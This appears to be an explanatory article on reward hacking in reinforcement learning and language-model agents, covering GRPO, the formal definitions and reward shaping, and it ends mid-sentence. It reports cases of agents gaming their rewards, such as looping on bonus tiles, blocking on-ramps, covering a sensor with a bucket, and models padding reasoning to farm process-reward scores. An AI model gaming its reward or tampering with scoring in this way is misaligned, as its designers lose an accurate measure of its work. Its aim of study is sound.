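# Reward hacking and shortcut policies in language-model agents trained on long tasks

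## How a language-model agent is trained on a long task

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program finds a way to raise the score that doesn't serve, or even damages, the purpose behind it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, in which a program steers a boat on a grid of a few cells. The boat is meant to do laps of a square track with four arrow tiles, all pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow earns 3 points, and every move subtracts 1. The boat can earn the same total without ever getting round the track by repeatedly moving onto one arrow tile and backing off it. Language models settled on this routine when Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained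 them on a text version of the puzzle.

A shortcut policy is a simple routine that collects reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Training can end in one either because the shortcut earns more reward than any other policy or because exploration stops before the agent finds a policy that earns more. Both reasons matter outside toy puzzles. In disaster relief, for example, the highest-scoring plan for distributing supplies can leave whole districts with nothing.

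### Agent, environment and reward

A language-model agent is a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, together with some means of acting on what it writes. The agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect, such as a web browser, a code repository, a simulated shop or a grid drawn in characters. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the model writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as a search, and receives an observation such as the search results. After a number of these rounds, it writes a final answer and stops. Each round is called a step or turn, and the trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one attempt at the task.

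The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, so training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point usually produce different trajectories. Training depends on this variation because it can only reinforce what the model tries.

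Two easily confused quantities describe how well an attempt went. The written reward is the number that the training program computes and the agent is trained to increase; on the track, it is 3 points for each arrow tile minus 1 for each move. The intended objective is what the designers wanted the agent to do, which was to complete laps. Leike and colleagues could measure the intended objective because they had built the environment. They kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counted clockwise progress around the track minus counter-clockwise progress. Outside such test environments, designers don't have this second score. As Leike and colleagues observe, it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that the designer hopes for.

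Rewards add up over an attempt, and the return is their sum from a given step onward. One round trip on the arrow tile brings 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so fifty moves of it bring a return of about 25. Designers can also make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step t, the return from that step is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

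As γ rises from 0 to 1, the agent goes from counting only the next reward to counting all future rewards in full. The choice of γ can determine what an agent is able to learn. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the same boat track, sets γ at 0.9 and reports that with a lower γ the agent never learned the loop, because the next arrow tile was too many moves away to matter.

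Language-model training mostly avoids this difficulty by not discounting future rewards. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which is mathematically safe because every attempt ends. On a 64-step task, a single reward of 1 at the end is worth 1 at the outset with no discounting, about 0.53 with γ at 0.99, and about 0.001 with γ at 0.9. If a language model trained at γ = 1 falls into a short-sighted routine, the discount factor is therefore not the cause.

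### Rewards along the way and rewards at the end

A reward is dense if the training program gives it at many steps, and sparse if it does so rarely, in the extreme case only once at the end. The boat track has a dense reward, while the tasks in *Self-Credit* have a sparse one, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Sparse rewards have two main attractions. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, advises that a goal should specify what the designers want to achieve, not how to achieve it, and a single reward for success does this. Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are also harder to hack because they have fewer components, whereas each reward a designer adds is another one the policy can learn to collect for its own sake.

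A single reward of 0 or 1 is harder to learn from when the task is long, because it is the only feedback on the whole attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agent tasks and cites one software-engineering setup in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent gets each turn right 95% of the time and any wrong turn ruins the attempt, it will complete a 64-turn task in fewer than 4% of its attempts. The rest will score 0, whether the agent went wrong at the first turn or the last.

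Even when an attempt succeeds or fails for a clear reason, the outcome carries little information about that reason. This is called the credit assignment problem. In Zhang's example, one bad tool call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, and dozens of sound actions afterwards receive the same penalty as the mistake. In his survey, Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main purpose is to divide credit more finely.

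So designers are tempted to add intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping. A designer might give partial credit for each record correctly updated, for each test passed, or, on the track, for each arrow tile crossed in the right direction. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, rewards progress at each turn, on the ground that one score for a whole trajectory is a severe bottleneck on long tasks. Without some such help, an agent may never finish the task often enough to learn from it. But the rewards then depend on how the agent does the task as well as on whether it succeeds, and this can go wrong. The arrow tiles reward parts of a lap, so a boat can keep earning rewards by repeating the same part.

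### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The rest of the training procedure uses the written rewards to update the model. The usual method for language-model agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents.

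Any method of this kind needs a baseline to show whether a score of 10, for example, is good for a given task. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the score. That network is typically about as large as the agent and uses a lot of memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, so it doesn't need the second network.

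A round of training begins with one task and a group of G attempts at it, all by the current model. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. The training program computes the written reward $r_i$ of each attempt, subtracts the group's mean, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. What comes out is the attempt's advantage:

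$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens the model wrote in each attempt become more probable in the same context if the attempt's advantage was positive, and less probable if it was negative. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes. The next round starts from the updated model.

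For example, a group of four attempts at the boat track might receive written rewards of 22, 22, 10 and 4. The mean is 58 / 4 = 14.5. The squared distances from the mean average 60.75, so the standard deviation is √60.75, or about 7.79.

| Attempt | Written reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 22 | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 10 | −4.5 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 4 | −10.5 | −1.35 |

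(*DeepSeekMath* leaves open which version of the standard deviation it means. The version that statisticians use for samples would be exactly 9 here, and would give 0.83, 0.83, −0.50 and −1.17. The signs and the order stay the same.)

Training makes the third attempt less likely even though its reward is positive, because 10 is below the group's average. The calculation also doesn't include laps completed. If the first two boats spent the whole attempt on one arrow tile while the third made slow progress around the track, the update would favour staying on the tile.

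GRPO has two mechanisms that limit how far one round can move the model. The first, clipping, removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference copy of itself. Neither depends on the quality of the reward. Group size varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts per question, while Çağatan and Zhao drew 4, each up to 50 moves long.

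GRPO was developed on tasks where a model writes one answer and receives one score, and two of its features cause problems on long tasks. One is that, in its standard form, it gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the method from older ones and finds that a single number per attempt follows naturally if the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted. The boat track instead gives a reward at every move, but the program adds these rewards into one total before it compares attempts. Within an attempt, a move that earned 3 points therefore receives the same advantage as a move that lost 1. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the dilemma of uniform credit assignment. Some variants treat steps separately. One that *DeepSeekMath* tried scores each step of the reasoning, normalizes those scores across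 the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward.

The other problem is that a group contributes nothing to the comparison when all its attempts score the same. Subtracting the mean leaves every attempt at zero, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps it there, provided that the program adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *GEAR* (2026) does. For the agent above, with its 4% chance of finishing a 64-turn task, about 86% of groups of four would contain no successes. Even with 64 attempts per group, about 9% of groups would contain none.

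This gives designers another reason to add intermediate rewards, but it also means that even a small one can have a large effect. Suppose all four attempts fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.1 for some promising-looking action. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. The advantages would be the same if one attempt had completed the whole task for a reward of 1 and the rest had scored 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A small bonus can therefore produce the same advantages as a real success when no attempt in the group succeeds, which is the case for most groups on a task that the agent hardly ever finishes.

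### Greedy strategies

A greedy strategy takes whatever gives the most reward now, ignoring later steps. Researchers also call a policy greedy if it always picks the action with the highest estimated long-run return, and such a policy need not be short-sighted. Barto's handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual warning that acting for immediate reward can cut off access to later rewards and so lower the return.

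It can, but it doesn't have to. For example, a repair crew might have three hours and four one-hour jobs, worth 9, 7, 4 and 2 points. If the jobs don't affect one another, a greedy crew that always takes the most valuable remaining job earns 9 + 7 + 4 = 20 points, the highest possible total.

Suppose the 9-point job is to take down an unsafe bridge, and the jobs worth 7 and 4 are on the far side of it. The crew can still earn 20 points by crossing first, doing both jobs, and coming back to take down the bridge. A greedy crew takes down the bridge in the first hour, can then reach only the 2-point job, and finishes with 11. Unlike the boat on its arrow tile, the greedy crew does badly even by the written reward.

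## What counts as reward hacking, and what only looks like it

The crew that took down the bridge first and the boat that stayed on one arrow tile each followed a simple routine and failed at the job. The crew could have earned more points by working in a better order, so a more thorough search for high-scoring policies would have helped it. That search wouldn't have helped the boat, which couldn't have earned any more by doing laps. Researchers have called both kinds of failure reward hacking, and the two main formal definitions differ on what counts.

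### Reward functions that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which is the written reward, with a true reward, which is the intended objective expressed as a number. Let J(π) be the return that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

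$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A written reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the written reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. A switch that raises one reward and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count as hacking.

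In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the written reward covers only some of the rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Written reward for the attic only | Written reward for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the written reward counts only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its written reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the written reward counts the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable. No change of rooms can raise the written reward while lowering the true one, because any gain in written reward adds at least 1 point to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen removes at most 1.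 But an unhackable reward doesn't ensure that the agent does the whole job. A robot trained on this one might never clean the kitchen, since it would gain nothing by doing so.

The second pair is also unhackable only because the robot's choices are all-or-nothing. If the robot can act at random, it can clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a written reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random one raises the written reward and lowers the true one, so the pair becomes hackable.

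Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and a set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, the set must include some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all the policies in the same order). The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone meets the condition. So does the set of policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, so considering only high-scoring policies doesn't avoid the problem.

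The proof is simplest if a policy can choose at random between two other policies at the start of an attempt and follow its choice throughout. Suppose one policy is the best under both rewards and another is the worst under both. A mixture that follows the best with some probability, and otherwise the worst, can have any value in between. Suppose another policy, X, has the same value as a 60% mixture (one with a 60% chance of following the best) under the written reward, but the same value as a 40% mixture under the true reward. X is then better than a 50% mixture under the written reward and worse under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, which means both rewards rank all policies identically.

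The result is more favourable for finite sets of policies, where Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. Each policy has a list of visit counts, recording how often it takes each action in each state, and these lists, treated as points, must not all lie on a single line. A set of only two policies always breaks this condition. Two reward functions that both distinguish between those policies rank them either in the same order, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

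Language models sample their actions, so the exception for finite sets offers their designers little help. Strictly speaking, though, the main theorem may not cover these models either. It assumes an open set of policies, which requires that training could adjust the probability of each action in each situation separately, and a model has far fewer parameters than situations it could face.

A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine deliberately faulty rewards, and Skalse and colleagues count five that led to reward hacking in training. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a reward is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a reversal even when the reversal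 depends on a policy that training would never find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet the mere possibility would make a dishwashing reward hackable.

### Falling below a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a written reward. They have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind and pick a measure that tracks the objective within it. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the written reward is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

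A base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, represents this ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulator it is a standard model of human driving. Let R be the true reward and $\tilde{R}$ the written one. The written reward is an r-correlated proxy if, over the states s and actions a that the base policy produces,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r, \quad r > 0$$

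This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. J is scaled here so that it gives the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The proxy itself is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has this defect.

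In the simulator, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so the correlation between average speed and true reward in ordinary traffic could not be used to predict what would happen when cars did. The breakdown of that correlation explains the failure, but the formal test for reward hacking is only whether the true reward has dropped below that of the base policy.

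### Where the two definitions disagree

Laidlaw and colleagues reject Skalse and colleagues' earlier definition because they think almost no realistic written reward could pass it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as the less strict of the two. The definitions differ, for example, on rewards that were never reasonable. If a programmer mistakenly reverses the sign of the true reward, the written and true rewards form a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't count this as reward hacking, because the correlation between the two rewards is −1 and the written reward was never a proxy for the objective.

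They also disagree about training that helps at first and then goes too far. Suppose it passes through three policies:

| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10 | 10 |
| After some training | 20 | 16 |
| After more training | 30 | 12 |

The last stage of training raised the written reward and lowered the true reward, which is enough to make the two rewards a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred, because the final policy's true reward of 12 is still higher than the reference policy's 10. If the final true reward had been 8, the policy would have met their definition of hacking.

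Their threshold is useful in practice because a designer whose trained policy does worse than the base policy should use the base policy instead. But whether a behavior counts as reward hacking then depends on how good the base policy is. Çağatan and Zhao's language models scored near the minimum on the boat track before training, so the arrow-tile routine could not make them much worse. This standard example of reward hacking might therefore not qualify if the untrained model is the base policy, though it would if the base policy usually completed some laps.

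### More, the same or less

Comparing how much reward the shortcut policy and the intended policy receive under the written reward on the same task is the most useful way to decide what to repair, but neither definition makes this comparison directly. The intended policy is the highest-reward policy that achieves the intended objective and that the agent could carry out. The shortcut can receive more reward than the intended policy, the same amount or less.

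If a shortcut earns more reward than the intended behavior, the reward is wrong. When cars are rewarded for average speed, blocking the on-ramps earns more than driving normally, so better training would only make the cars block them more reliably. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* sorts such mistakes into three types. A reward can include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, such as giving too little weight to smooth driving relative to commute time. It can use a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed for commute time. Or it can measure the right thing over too small an area, such as the highway but not the ramps.

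*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from loosely constrained environments, where the scoring is reasonable but a glitch or missing rule lets the agent bypass the challenge. The usual remedy for a loosely constrained environment is to fix the bug or enforce the rule, which is sometimes easier than fixing the reward. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment's rules together define the task. In both cases, the reward as written ranks the shortcut above the intended policy in the current environment.

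If a shortcut and the intended behavior earn the same reward, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. A lap of the boat track takes eight moves and crosses four arrow tiles, which earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Four round trips on a single tile also take eight moves and earn 4 points. Çağatan and Zhao call the lap-completing policy "globally optimal", which is true of the hidden score, but under the written reward it only ties for the most points.

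A tie doesn't make a pair of rewards hackable, because Skalse and colleagues require the written reward to rise. But a small mistake while doing laps is enough to break the tie in favor of staying on the tile. In fifty moves, a boat that completes six laps and wastes two moves bumping into a wall earns 24 − 2 = 22 points, while a boat that never leaves its tile earns 25. Switching from the first policy to the second gains 3 points and loses six laps, so the boat track is hackable. A perfect score is also easier to earn on the tile, because the boat has only two moves to learn.

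If the shortcut earns **less** than the intended policy, the written reward already favours the intended policy, and training has failed to find it. The bridge crew is an example. People disagree about whether to call this reward hacking. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a widely used list of cases, includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Leike and colleagues draw a related distinction between specification problems, where the written reward differs from the hidden score, and robustness problems, where the two are identical and the difficulty lies in earning them.

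Skalse and colleagues point out that some known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the written reward. Training often settles on a mediocre policy, so their definition doesn't assume the agent finds the best one. Suppose an agent starts with a written and a true reward of 5 each, and training leads it to a shortcut with a written reward of 8 and a true reward of 2. The intended policy would have earned 20 under both. The shortcut earns less than that, but it still raises the written reward at the expense of the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would also class this result as hacking if the written reward was a correlated proxy for the starting policy. However, the proxy wouldn't be hackable in their sense if the intended policy is optimal.

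So the "less" case can include real reward hacking, but only where the written reward differs from the objective. For the bridge crew they never differ, because the points are the whole purpose of the work. In every "less" case, better exploration can solve the problem without any change to the reward, whereas in the "more" case it helps the agent find the shortcut.

### Tampering, misgeneralisation and incompetence

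Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the score. In one of Leike and colleagues' environments, an agent waters tomato plants and earns a reward for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered while the plants dry out. The on-ramp cars, by comparison, achieved a high average speed without tampering with how it was measured.

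Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists it as one of six categories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead describes it as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Skalse and colleagues also consider the line between tampering and other hacking imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize every form of tampering if the state of the environment recorded its effects. The bucket falls under "more" in the test because standing in it earns the maximum reward at every step. Tampering is still worth separating from other hacks because the designer can respond by protecting the sensor or the scoring program, which would have done nothing about the on-ramps.

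Goal misgeneralisation is a failure that appears when conditions change after training. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition in which the agent still has the abilities needed for the intended goal in the new conditions, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent that other goal internally.

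This case looks like the boat track because running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward during training. But the CoinRun agents fetched the coin throughout training, as their designers wanted, while the boat on its tile had already failed before anyone changed the track. A success rate can also hide misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, ignoring the coin, reached it in 55.50%. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could plausibly explain the gap.

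Another of Shah and colleagues' examples is harder to separate from the "less" case. An agent earns rewards by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It learns continuously in a world that never resets. As it gets better at chopping, it clears nearly all the trees and then earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to hold back. Sustainable chopping earns the most under the written reward, so by the test this is a failure to find the better policy. Shah and colleagues class it as goal misgeneralisation because, until it cleared the trees, the agent had been so inept that chopping faster always increased its reward. Both descriptions fit, because the reward was right and the agent's own progress had changed the conditions in which it was learning.

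An agent that is merely incompetent neither earns the reward nor achieves the objective. Shah and colleagues took an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, and turned its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The distinction affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that giving an agent a better understanding of its surroundings should reduce incompetence, but an agent that is already pursuing the wrong goal may then pursue it more effectively.

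A low hidden score is not enough to establish reward hacking. One untrained model in Çağatan and Zhao's tests averaged −9.06 on the hidden score of the boat track, which they describe as a clear exploit. But its written reward was −19.94, when a perfect arrow-tile routine would have earned 25, so it hardly exploited that reward. Its hidden score rose to 21.96 once its instructions included completing laps, so much of the failure seems to have come from not knowing the task.

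### An agent that ends its attempt early

One of Leike and colleagues' environments puts a robot on a small island. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the attempt, and every move loses 1. The robot isn't waterproof, so entering the water also ends the attempt. Çağatan and Zhao found that their smaller models learned to head for the water.

Suppose the goal is five moves away and the water is three moves away. Reaching the goal earns 50 − 5 = 45 points, entering the water earns −3, and wandering for all fifty moves earns −50. If one attempt in a group of four ends in the water and the other three wander, GRPO reinforces entering the water as strongly as it would have reinforced reaching the goal instead, because it scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group.

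By the test, this is a "less" case, since drowning earns 48 points less than reaching the goal. It also isn't reward hacking under either formal definition, because Leike and colleagues define the hidden score here as identical to the written reward. Two identical reward functions can't rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and a policy that is optimal for one can't do worse than the base policy under the other. Some of the failure was also incompetence. Çağatan and Zhao inspected the attempts and found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the attempt.

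But the identical scores leave out part of what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues write that the robot should stay out of the water even while it is learning, and they supply its distance from the water as a separate safety signal. The owner of such a robot would probably prefer a lost robot to a broken one. If the intended objective includes this preference, then switching from wandering to drowning raises the written reward but lowers the intended objective, so the pair is hackable. In that case, the written reward still ranks the best policy first, but it ranks these two failures in the wrong order. Until the agent finds the goal, the ranking of failures is the only information training can use.

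*DSSE* (2023) describes the same problem in a simulated drone search over a grid and treats it as a fault in the reward. A drone lost 1,000 points for leaving the grid but about 2,000 for searching without finding the target, so the drones learned to leave at once. The fix was to raise the penalty for leaving to 100,000 points.

Whether leaving was a "less" case depends on how well a drone could search. Suppose a successful search earned 0 points overall. A drone that found the target in a fraction p of its attempts would average −2,000 × (1 − p), which beats the −1,000 for leaving only if p is above one half. If a drone could never succeed more than half the time, no available policy scored higher than leaving, and more exploration would not have changed that.

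*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. If every reward is negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes that action, because death is worth the same as receiving 0 forever. On an island with no goal to reach, walking into the water would be the best policy under the written reward, and the only error would be in the reward.

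## When the greedy strategy really does pay more

On an island with no goal, the robot's best option is to walk into the water. But a shortcut can also earn the most under the reward as written even when the agent can finish the task. Better exploration then only helps the agent find the shortcut sooner. The cause may be the discount factor, the length of the attempt, a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, or a goal missing from the reward.

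### Discounting and the length of the attempt

Suppose a shortcut pays 1 point at every step of a 50-step attempt. The intended task pays nothing until step 50, when it pays 60, and the agent has no time for both. Without discounting, the task is worth 60 and the shortcut 50. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, and the first step's reward counted in full, the shortcut's return is

$$1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots + 0.98^{49} = \frac{1 - 0.98^{50}}{1 - 0.98} \approx 31.8$$

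and the task's return is

$$60 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 22.3$$

The shortcut is now worth over 9 points more, although neither reward has changed. The two policies are worth the same when the discount factor γ is about 0.993, so even at γ = 0.99 the shortcut is worth more, at 39.5 compared with 36.7.

But discounting rarely explains a shortcut in language-model training, because GRPO on whole trajectories usually doesn't discount rewards. It would compare 60 with 50 and favour finishing the task over taking the shortcut. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility of setting γ below 1 to keep responses short, since this shrinks the final reward more for longer responses. On a long agent task with rewards along the way, the same setting could make a shortcut the best policy.

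Even without discounting, the length of the attempt affects which strategy earns more reward. If the designers allow 70 steps, the shortcut keeps earning reward and reaches a total of 70, while finishing the task still earns a single reward of 60. If they end the attempt after 40 steps, the agent earns nothing from the task because it can't finish in time.

The better choice also depends on how reliable the agent is. An agent that finishes the task in 80% of its attempts, and earns nothing in the rest, averages 48 points, which is less than the shortcut's 50. It would have to succeed more than five times in six for the task to earn more than the shortcut. A small chance of error at each step lowers the task's value in much the same way as a discount. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 50 steps in about 36% of its attempts, so the task is worth about 21.9 points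 to it. The shortcut is the better choice for this agent under the written reward, but it would not be if the agent became reliable enough. If an agent could finish reliably but no attempt in its group does, GRPO has no reward of 60 to compare with 50, and training may settle on the shortcut even though it earns less.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a shortcut in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats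 and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not earn as many points.

In an earlier case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres back. Because riding away carried no penalty, each lap earned as much reward as 60 metres of real progress, even though it ended where it began.

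A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each ordinary move costs 1 point, and the move into the goal pays 100. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 3 for each ordinary move towards the goal. Two neighbouring positions, A and B, are enough to show what goes wrong:

| Move | Without bonus | With progress bonus |
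|---|---|---|
| A to B (towards the goal) | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B to A (away from the goal) | −1 | −1 |
| Round trip | −2 | 1 |

The agent earns 1 point for each round trip, as the boat does on its arrow tile. With no time limit, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

With a limit of 50 moves, the fault is harder to notice. An agent that starts at the far end and rides straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. If it first goes back and forth for 46 moves, it earns 23 + 106 = 129. The best policy still reaches the goal, but as late as possible, so a designer who checked only the success rate would miss the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the accumulation, but the paper notes that it can still change which attempts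 the reward favours.

Language models can exploit repeated bonuses in their reasoning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. When they added up the scores, as is usual, a model learned to write only preparatory "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. For example, if each preparatory step scores 0.5 and a solution attempt with some mistakes scores −1.2 in total, three preparatory steps score 1.5 on their own but only 0.3 with the attempt included. Each further preparatory step adds another 0.5. When they instead valued an answer by its lowest-scoring remaining step, extra good steps added nothing, which greatly reduced the hacking. Mixing in a small share of rewards for correct final answers reduced it further.

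A repeatable bonus doesn't have to be large for the greedy strategy to yield more reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent that moves between three states indefinitely and tries to maximise its average reward per step. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0. An intermediate state, which the agent must pass through to reach the goal, gives −1. The goal gives a large reward, M, and sends the agent back to the ordinary state, where it has to wait a long time.

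Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designers see the intermediate state as a sign of progress and give 5 points (M/20) for each step spent there. Under this reward, the full cycle earns 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. This small bonus is enough because the agent can collect it at every step but reaches the goal at most once every hundred steps on average. Marklund and colleagues name reward shaping as one source of this mistake, though they focus on rewards learned from human choices. They prove the result only for this small environment and expect similar behaviour in larger ones.

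### Shaping that preserves the ranking of policies

A progress bonus becomes safe if the agent has to pay it back when it loses the progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the training program adds

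$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one, and vice versa.

For the two positions above, let γ be 1, Φ(A) be 0 and Φ(B) be 3. Moving forward earns 3 − 1 = 2, as before, but moving back now earns −3 − 1 = −4. The round trip loses 2 points, the same as it would without a bonus.

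The same cancellation happens over any attempt. If the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the shaping rewards contribute

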